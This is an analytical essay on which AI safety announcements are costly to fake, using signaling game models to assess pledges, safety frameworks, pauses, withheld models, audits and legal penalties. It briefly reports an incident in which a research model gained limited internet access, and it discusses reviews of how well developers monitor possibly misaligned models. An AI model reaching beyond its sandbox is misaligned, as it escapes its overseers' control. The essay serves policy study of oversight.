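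## Which AI safety announcements are costly to fake?

AI developers have no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions register, so outsiders mostly rely on a developer's own announcements to learn how much it spends on safety or how often it has held back a model. Outsiders can still ask what the same announcement would have cost a developer that cared only about profit.

### The game with AI developers

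A committed developer would give up some profit to prevent its models from causing harm, while one that cares only about profit would not. The observers are customers, investors, staff and governments. Real investment consists of the researchers and computing power used to make a model safer, and the sales lost as a result. A cosmetic measure might be a safety test too easy for any model to fail, or a policy with no conditions for stopping a release.

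In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but it shows how a reputation for safety could benefit a developer by attracting recruits. It also shows why rivals would want to copy whatever recruits can see, which isn't much until they have joined.

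*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) was an early attempt to apply signaling theory to AI development. In this account, a signal can be anything outsiders see a developer do, even if the developer never meant it as a message. Rosenstock argues that statements of ethical commitment can't show ethical intent by themselves, because they carry information only if developers who make them also behave differently. Developers can send some signals without changing their behaviour, but those that send costly ones may not survive against their competitors. Developers who know that a signal earns rewards may also work on the signal instead of their conduct.

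Sincerity is harder to judge in AI than in egg farming. A farmer can open a barn to visitors at little risk, but evidence that an AI system is safe may expose trade secrets, users' data or security weaknesses, as Brundage explains in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. A committed developer may therefore look as secretive as one that cares only about profit.

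Committed developers may also disagree about what safety requires. Amodei thinks a general pause would be undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A developer that sincerely believed this would keep training its models, as would one interested only in profit. An expensive act of restraint is therefore stronger evidence that a developer is committed to safety than the lack of one is evidence that it is indifferent.

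### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four mechanisms that make a signal costly. It uses a classification that Quek (2021) developed for states. The mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
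|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Checks on AI systems that continue for years |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover some of the money | Research into models that people can interpret |

In the reference game, tying hands works through the penalty, F. A developer that keeps its promise loses nothing by making it. An insincere developer weighs the reward against what it would lose if exposed.

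Sunk and installment costs work more like k, because an imitator has to pay them too. They deter an imitator only if they use up the whole reward, in which case a committed developer would also gain nothing unless it valued what the money bought.

A reducible cost can avoid this waste. Suppose a developer pays a deposit and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. A committed developer recovers the full deposit. An imitator spends 20 on a cosmetic measure and loses the deposit if observers catch it. If they catch half of all fakes and the imitator keeps its reward of 100 either way, a deposit of 160 is enough to deter it.

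Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's report gives Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude in 2022 as an example of an installment cost. Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product, and so gave up revenue it could not recover later. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the report's view that Anthropic was "showing its willingness to avoid" the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. The report contrasted this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks released alongside the model. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the criticism led to a confrontation with its chief executive, Sam Altman.

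Delaying a release costs a developer revenue only if it has a model ready to release, so a developer whose model isn't ready could claim to be holding it back without losing any money. Observers also can't learn anything from a delay until they hear about it, and Futurism treats Amodei's later account of Anthropic's decision to delay as part of the company's carefully crafted image. Anthropic may have lost revenue, but a reader in 2022 had little chance to draw any conclusion from that.

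### What carries over from states

Patell and Guest (2026) model the same four mechanisms for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs work poorly as signals here because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. Trust gives the aggressive state time to become dominant, so it is willing to bear costs at least as high to look restrained.

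Something similar could happen with developers. So far, a good reputation has been worth the same to both types of firm. But suppose it also spares a developer from outside tests that would cost it 60. A committed developer would run equivalent tests anyway and save nothing, while a profit-only developer would skip them and save 60. The profit-only developer would then pay up to 160 for a reputation worth 100 to the committed one. Spending alone could distinguish the two only if the committed developer valued the spending itself at more than 60.

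Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may look small compared with what a state could gain once it has the technology. The type shift problem is that a state's intentions change as its power grows or as new people take charge. Both problems apply to companies. A fine that would ruin a start-up might be a minor expense for the same firm ten years later, and its new shareholders may care less about safety than its founders did.

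The extreme version of the argument probably doesn't apply to companies. Patell and Guest worry that a dominant state could outgrow the international system, so that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Even a powerful company still answers to courts for now, and its staff can leave.

Reducible costs may be among the more promising ways to make a commitment credible. For example, a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. This seems easier for companies, which already sign contracts with deposits and penalties. But the deposit has to grow with what a developer could gain by breaking its commitment, or the developer will eventually be better off forfeiting it.

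### Calls for regulation

The following table sorts AI developers' announcements roughly from the cheapest to fake to the most expensive.

| Announcement | What an insincere developer would pay to copy it |
|---|---|
| Call for regulation | Staff time, plus a small chance of a law it dislikes |
| Pledge or published safety framework | Staff time, plus embarrassment if it breaks its word |
| Promise of 20% of its computing power | Almost nothing until the safety team asks for it |
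| Promise not to train without safeguards | Little until the promise binds, then a delay or a loss of trust |
| Eleven-day pause after an incident | Up to eleven days of progress, less the value of the repairs |
| Six-week training delay | Up to six weeks of progress, if the model was otherwise on schedule |
| Restricting a finished model | The lost sales, if it could have served the customers |

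Amodei's essay of November 2026 outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to control the pace of the most advanced development. The call for regulation could be sincere, since a developer that wants to be careful can do so more easily if the law makes its competitors careful too. It could also be self-interested, since calling for regulation earns goodwill and a say when politicians write the rules, which may burden smaller rivals more.

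Calling for a law costs a developer very little. If the law would cost the developer 500 and the developer's support raises its chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected cost is 5, a quarter of what a cosmetic measure costs in the reference game.

Lobbying on particular bills is better evidence. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* contrasts Amodei's support for government testing and auditing with lobbying against the testing and auditing that California regulators proposed. ControlAI campaigns for stricter rules, and a committed developer can support testing and still think a particular proposal is bad. But a developer that praised regulation in general and opposed every bill would give up nothing for its principles. Anthropic has gone somewhat further by starting to work with embedded evaluators before any law required it.

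### Pledges and frameworks

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one, so having one doesn't set any of them apart. The Future of Life Institute, which assessed developers' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

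The five developers published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so a profit-only developer would have had to write something anyway. A committed developer might write the same document to decide, before commercial pressure arrives, what its staff should do when a test goes badly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A developer could welcome that influence because it wanted good rules or because it wanted rules it already met.

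Pledges tend to become more expensive to keep. In 2023 Google promised to publish reports for all significant new models, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) cites reporting that Google broke the promise. The centre's explanation is that more capable models may earn more, so a developer loses more if transparency requirements delay them. Suppose a report delays a release by a month, and a developer that breaks its promise loses 50 through damage to its reputation. The developer will publish the report if the delay would lose it 10, but will break the promise once the delay would lose it 100, even if it cares as much about safety as before.

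AI Lab Watch suggests conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one developer to take alone. A developer would promise to act if assured that all other leading developers would too, and would explain how it could get that assurance. An insincere developer could make this promise with little risk of having to act if it expected a rival to refuse. The explanation is therefore the informative part, because a developer that names a realistic test of its rivals' commitment would find it harder to claim later that they never met it.

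### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over the next four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The promise looked more serious than a statement of principles because OpenAI had specified how much computing power the team would get, and its product teams wanted that computing power too.

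The amount was smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year when it made the promise and its capacity then doubled annually. It would have 1,500 units over the four years. Giving the team 20 units a year would use 80 of them, or about 5%.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised share, citing people familiar with its work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI that month, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

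The people who asked for the promise may well have been sincere, while those who controlled the computers had other priorities. Such a company has no single type, and outsiders can't tell which group will prevail next. On a less charitable reading, the promise helped OpenAI recruit safety researchers at a time of public worry about AI, and nobody outside could check how it used its computers. Either way, announcing the 20% promise cost OpenAI almost nothing. It would have become a costly signal only when the team received the computing power and outsiders could confirm this.

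### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, bound the company more tightly. GovAI explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

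Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

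*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, explains how such a policy can work without being ironclad. A company that falls short of its own published standard will be embarrassed, so it tries hard to meet the standard. This embarrassment is the penalty, F, in the reference game, and the policy's effect depends on how large F is.

Suppose the reward of 100 arrives evenly over five years. The original promise lasted 29 months, so a developer would have collected 48 by then. If the embarrassment of dropping the promise takes away only 30, a developer that never meant to stop still gains 18, before subtracting the cost of writing the policy. A sincere developer that changed its mind when its rivals sped up would leave the same record.

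Critics disagreed about how heavily to penalize Anthropic for the change. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old commitments but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking promises. That position makes sense in the reference game, because if observers excuse every broken promise that had become unwise to keep, companies can make promises without risking a penalty.

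Investors, at least, did not penalize Anthropic enough to keep it from raising money. Nine months after the rewrite, it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It might have raised even more with the old policy in place, but a developer that cared only about profit would not have concluded that breaking a safety promise was ruinous.

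Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions of the policy between February and July 2026. At least one tightened it by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's update log. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A developer might revise its policy often because it is learning, or because it wants to move a limit before reaching it. Outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to find out which.

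In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The announcement appeared in an amended prospectus and was based on the company's rate of progress and expected future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic had reasons besides candor to disclose this. A company selling shares has to disclose its risks or face lawsuits, and some investors would have read this disclosure as an advertisement.

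### Pauses and delays

Stopping work costs more than writing about it. By its own account, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A developer committed to safety would stop to find out what went wrong, but one that cared only about profit might do the same, because a model that gets online unexpectedly could leak the company's secrets or expose it to lawsuits. If OpenAI could use the computers for other work during the pause, it also lost less than eleven days' worth of computing.

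Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Ortutay reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, which makes it harder to explain as an emergency repair. More than 100 staff are also moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

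A six-week delay may be "very substantial" in a fast-moving industry, as Amodei says, but outsiders don't know the original schedule. A developer running late for ordinary reasons could present the delay as caution. Some of the security work would also protect the developer's own technology from theft.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after the six-week delay was announced. If the delay caused the rise, investors thought that a safer reputation, or a lower risk of disaster, was worth more than the lost time. In that case, the delay doesn't prove sacrifice, because a profit-only developer that expected the same response would have delayed too. This doesn't count against Anthropic's sincerity, since committed firms also come out ahead in a separating equilibrium. The share price is weak evidence of how investors saw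 the delay, however, because Amodei also proposed regulation in the essay that announced it.

### The model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) calls the decision not to release the model publicly a first.

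This announcement was harder to fake than the 2022 delay. The partners could use Mythos, so they knew it existed and could judge what it did. A developer without such a model could not have kept up the same claim for long.

Anthropic says that safety was its only motive for restricting access to its best product. On that account, it gave up sales to protect other people's software. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports a suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve everyone who would have wanted the product. If customers would have paid 100 for access but the company could serve only 30 of that demand, the restriction cost it at most 30, and less if partners paid for some of that capacity.

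A developer short of computers would lift the restriction when new ones arrived, while one worried about attacks would wait until its safeguards were ready. Outsiders could tell the two developers apart only if they knew both dates and the dates were far apart.

### Safety work that also sells

So far, the profit-only developer has gained only the reward from real investment. But much AI safety work also improves the product. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is safer, and customers will pay more for it.

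Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They combined models' results on standard tests into one score for general capability, then checked how closely results on safety tests correlated with it. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests. A developer could therefore make its models more capable and announce the result as progress on safety. They recommended that safety researchers focus on goals that can be separated from general capability.

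Suppose that, in the reference game, a real investment costs 120 but also raises the product's value by 30, and observers can verify that the work is real. A profit-only developer then nets 100 − 120 + 30 = 10, so it invests too, and observers can no longer tell from the investment which developers are committed.

If observers can't verify safety work directly, faking it is easier to deter when the real work also improves the product. In this example, with a penalty of 100, the detection rate needed to deter faking falls from 40% to 35%, and to 10% if the real work improves the product by 80.

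CSET lists investment in more interpretable models among its reducible costs, since a developer can offset the expense over time. That expense deters impostors if the developer recovers it by keeping a promise, as with a deposit, but not if it does so through sales of a better product, because an impostor can recover the money that way too.

Observers who want to know a developer's motives should therefore look for precautions that customers don't pay for, such as holding back a finished model or protecting against disasters so rare that no single customer would notice the protection. A developer that does only profitable safety work may leave serious risks unaddressed.

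### When a warning speeds up a rival

Announcing that a model is dangerous can also be costly because competitors may learn from it that the developer is ahead. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, reports that after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding also notes that OpenAI began a targeted effort on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough. Public records don't show whether the Mythos warning changed OpenAI's plans.

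In Ding's model, a lab finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves. It doesn't reveal how advanced the lab is, but labs that find dangers tend to be advanced, so a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. In the worked example, 70% of labs with such evidence are advanced. Speeding up adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Once the danger is known, speeding up also subtracts 6 in either case, so the rival speeds up only if it is at least 60% sure that the lab is advanced.

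If every lab with evidence published it, the rival would be 70% sure that a lab issuing a warning was advanced, and would always speed up. That would lower an advanced lab's payoff by 3 and a less advanced lab's by only 1, so advanced labs keep quiet more often. In equilibrium, a warning therefore leaves the rival exactly 60% sure that the lab is advanced, and the rival speeds up only some of the time.

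The outcome depends on what a lab gains by warning. The lab gains from lowering its own risk of harm in an industry-wide accident, worth 0.75 in the example, and from an outside reward, such as publicity or a subsidy. Preparing a warning costs a lab between 0 and 12.

| Outside reward for warning | Labs with evidence that warn | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
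|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

A warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore increase the overall risk if the rival speeds up more than 75% of the time. In Ding's model, a lab whose only benefit from a warning is safety won't publish one in that case, because the extra risk from the rival outweighs the protection. But if warnings also bring good publicity, a lab may publish one for the credit even when it makes everyone less safe.

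The labs in Ding's model differ in how advanced they are, not in how much they care about accidents, but we can also use its numbers to see what a warning reveals about motive. With no outside reward, an advanced lab that doesn't care about accidents at all never warns, while one that does care warns if preparing the warning costs less than about 0.4. With an outside reward of 3.25, and the rival responding as in the table, the indifferent lab warns if the cost is below 2.04 and the caring one if it is below 2.18. The reward produces five times as many warnings, but they are now very weak evidence of sincerity.

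If warning brings a total gain of 1 or less, there is a second equilibrium in which no lab warns, because a rival would treat any warning as proof of a lead and speed up at once. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule this out, but a stricter test does. Under that test, the rival should attribute an unexpected warning to the kind of lab that would gain from warning under the widest range of responses. Less advanced labs fit that description, so the rival should not speed up.

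The model doesn't include direct boasting. Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning about Mythos, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the danger alone. A developer that wanted to warn defenders without provoking a race could at least omit such results, although one whose warning was insincere would want to include them.

Ding's other remedy is a confidential channel to defenders. Suppose a confidential report reaches fewer defenders, and so lowers the accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3, but earns the same outside reward of 3.25. Advanced labs then send about a third of their reports confidentially. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. But customers and recruits can't reward a report they never hear about, so the reward would have to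 come from someone who sees it, such as a regulator.

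## Can outsiders detect and punish cosmetic AI safety work?

To apply the detection inequality to an AI developer, a regulator would need to know how often someone exposes cosmetic safety work, how often honest work comes under suspicion, and how much the developer loses when exposed. Nobody has measured the first two directly, since that would require knowing which safety work is cosmetic. The evidence covers narrower questions, such as how much of a pledge outsiders can confirm from published documents, and how specialists' views change when they read confidential ones.

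### Scoring companies on their pledges

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on areas such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that it had met, as shown by documents it had published by the end of 2024.

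The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a detailed description of a company's security could help a thief. A reader who took every zero for a broken promise would therefore wrongly accuse careful companies that don't publish evidence.

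High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models for the commitment to cover. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. That kept the scoring consistent, but a well-documented cosmetic measure would earn the same point as a real one, so the scorecard would probably detect almost no measures of that kind.

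Some indicators are more informative than the total. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately before discussing their disagreements, and they agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. If both were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was wrong about 14% of the time. They were judging only whether a document showed that a company had done something, which is easier than judging whether the work was any good.

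Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had compared, and estimated that a human judge would pick the same proposal as the experts 77% of the time. Choosing the better of two proposals is different from detecting a cosmetic measure, but suppose a reviewer misjudged 23% of cosmetic measures and 23% of real investments. With the reference game's original costs, any penalty above about 270 would then drive committed firms out of the market. Heavy penalties therefore seem risky when they depend on one expert's opinion of a research programme's merit. They are easier to justify for claims that can be checked against records, such as how much computing power a team received.

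### Promises that change between readings

A scorecard goes out of date quickly because developers rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

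Developers did not clearly announce 64% of the changes to their commitments. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

A reader who relies on developers' announcements would notice about 30% of weakened promises, which is one of the few usable estimates of a detection rate. In the reference game, a detection rate of 0.3 deters faking only if the penalty is at least 167. Someone who compared the documents line by line would catch far more, if the old version was still available. But developers changed the text of nine files and kept the same address or version label. Anthropic also withdrew three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers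 can't check the framework's list of changes against them.

Anthropic has been the most open developer about changes to its safety policy. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has published a marked-up copy of every revision, so readers don't have to compare versions themselves. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

A weaker promise isn't necessarily a sign of insincerity, since a developer might drop a test because it found a better one. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern because one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 results, and no second person coded them independently.

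California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to send updates to the EU's AI Office. Zhu points out that neither requires a list of what changed. An honest developer could write such a list with very little effort. If a developer left something out, anyone with both versions could prove that the list was false.

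### What reviewers find inside

Outsiders can't tell from published documents whether a safeguard works as its developer describes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of Anthropic's claims against unpublished material.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, using the internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its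 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outsider with only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. This is one comparison at one company, so it shows the direction of the error but not how large such errors usually are. Weak monitoring is also not necessarily cosmetic. Anthropic included the examples in the version it gave its reviewers, and a developer trying to hide the weakness could have left them out.

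Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, which makes the review's criticism more convincing. A favourable review on the same terms would be weaker evidence, since outsiders couldn't know how many unfavourable ones the developer had suppressed.

Poor evidence can also make a true claim look false. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

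METR later got much more access, and the gap between the public and private accounts became clearer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

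Readers still have to take much of this on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a developer with something to hide would give the same one. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

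On October 15, three weeks before that assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team and would not keep a veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

### How deep an audit would have to go

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but few developers have accepted this much scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside checks on whether developers follow their safety frameworks as limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

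Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier developers, and recommends that the most advanced developers soon reach the second, where auditors get more confidential information and examine the whole company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

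So even a developer that passes the best audit available today could have fooled its auditors. The lower levels are still useful. For example, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. That would have been enough to check whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the 20% it promised. A developer can make a research programme look better than it is more easily than it can falsify usage records that many of its engineers can see.

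They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. They would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. Because developers may choose and pay their auditors, the proposal includes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, although the limits they acknowledge reflect poorly on auditing.

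### Fines beside a developer's revenue

Three laws now attach penalties to false safety claims, but they cover different statements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

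New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It lets the attorney general sue large developers over false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU AI Act is much harsher, but it covers what a developer tells the European Commission, so a false press release wouldn't be enough by itself to bring a fine. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its obligations or for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. It has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. These laws are so new that there is hardly any enforcement record from which to estimate how often a violation leads to a fine.

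Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, and a reputation for safety is worth 1% of that, or $500 million. If faking it costs $100 million, the same proportion as in the reference game, a successful fake gains the developer $400 million.

| Maximum fine | Detection rate needed if exposure cancels the reward | Detection rate needed if the developer keeps the reward |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | 80% | None is high enough |
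| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | 80% | None is high enough |
| European Union, 3% of revenue: $1.5 billion | 20% | 27% |

The two state fines barely change the 80% needed with no penalty. If the developer kept its reward, California would have to prove 400 separate violations to cancel the gain, even if it caught every fake. $1 million is about a thousandth of one percent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public.

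The maximum European fine could deter this developer at a detection rate of 20%, which seems attainable for some claims. But the Commission must set fines in proportion to the offence and may rarely impose the maximum. If fines averaged a quarter of the maximum across exposed developers, the required detection rate would rise to 46%. If the reputation were worth 5% of revenue and still cost a fifth of its value to fake, the required rate would be 50% even with the full fine.

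Investors might add to the penalty. Ongena and colleagues found that exposure for greenwashing cost firms 0.63% of their market value. Suppose an AI developer caught faking safety work would lose the same share. If a false reputation for safety added 0.5% to its value and cost 0.1% to create, that loss alone would deter faking only if the chance of detection were at least about 63%. If the reputation added 1% and cost 0.2%, the loss wouldn't deter faking even if detection were certain.

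Lawsuits over harm to users may be the larger threat. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14 (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's safety claims were false, so the suits aren't evidence that its safety work is cosmetic, but they do show that states are willing to try to punish companies for safety claims they consider false.

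Many consumer-protection laws set a fine for each violation, and a court might count every affected customer separately. At $1,000 for each of a million users, the penalty would be $1 billion. In the example above, that would lower the required detection rate to 27%, or 40% if the developer kept its reward. Per-violation fines work best for harms that users experience and are much less useful against cosmetic work on catastrophic risks, which may not have harmed anyone yet.

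### Can the press do the regulator's work?

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market with no regulator. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media identify a developer's choice correctly with probability q, but users pay for their reports. Bad media are free and no better than a coin toss. Over time, developers and users copy the strategies that have earned the highest payoffs.

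Suppose adoption is worth 100 to a developer and safety adds 40 to its costs. If every user follows the good media, a safe developer expects 100q − 40 and an unsafe one expects 100(1 − q). Safety pays only if q is above 0.7. In the reference game's symbols, the condition is

(2q − 1)R > C − k.

With the same extra cost of 40 and no penalty, inspectors who never accused an honest firm needed a detection rate of only 0.4. The media need to be more accurate because their mistakes also drive customers away from safe developers. If safety adds 100 to a developer's costs, as in the original reference game, even perfect reporting can't make safety the more profitable choice.

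Users must also want the reports. Suppose a user gains 10 from a safe product and loses 20 from an unsafe one, and reports cost 1 and are right 80% of the time. Under the model's payoffs, paying for reports is worthwhile only while between 42% and 83% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better to avoid AI altogether, and above it they save money by trusting every developer. If good journalism makes enough developers safe, users can therefore stop paying for it, which gives developers a chance to cut corners again.

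In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, media coverage sometimes led to widespread adoption of safe products. Coverage failed to do this when reports were too unreliable, or when information or safety cost too much. More expensive reports had to be more accurate to have this effect.

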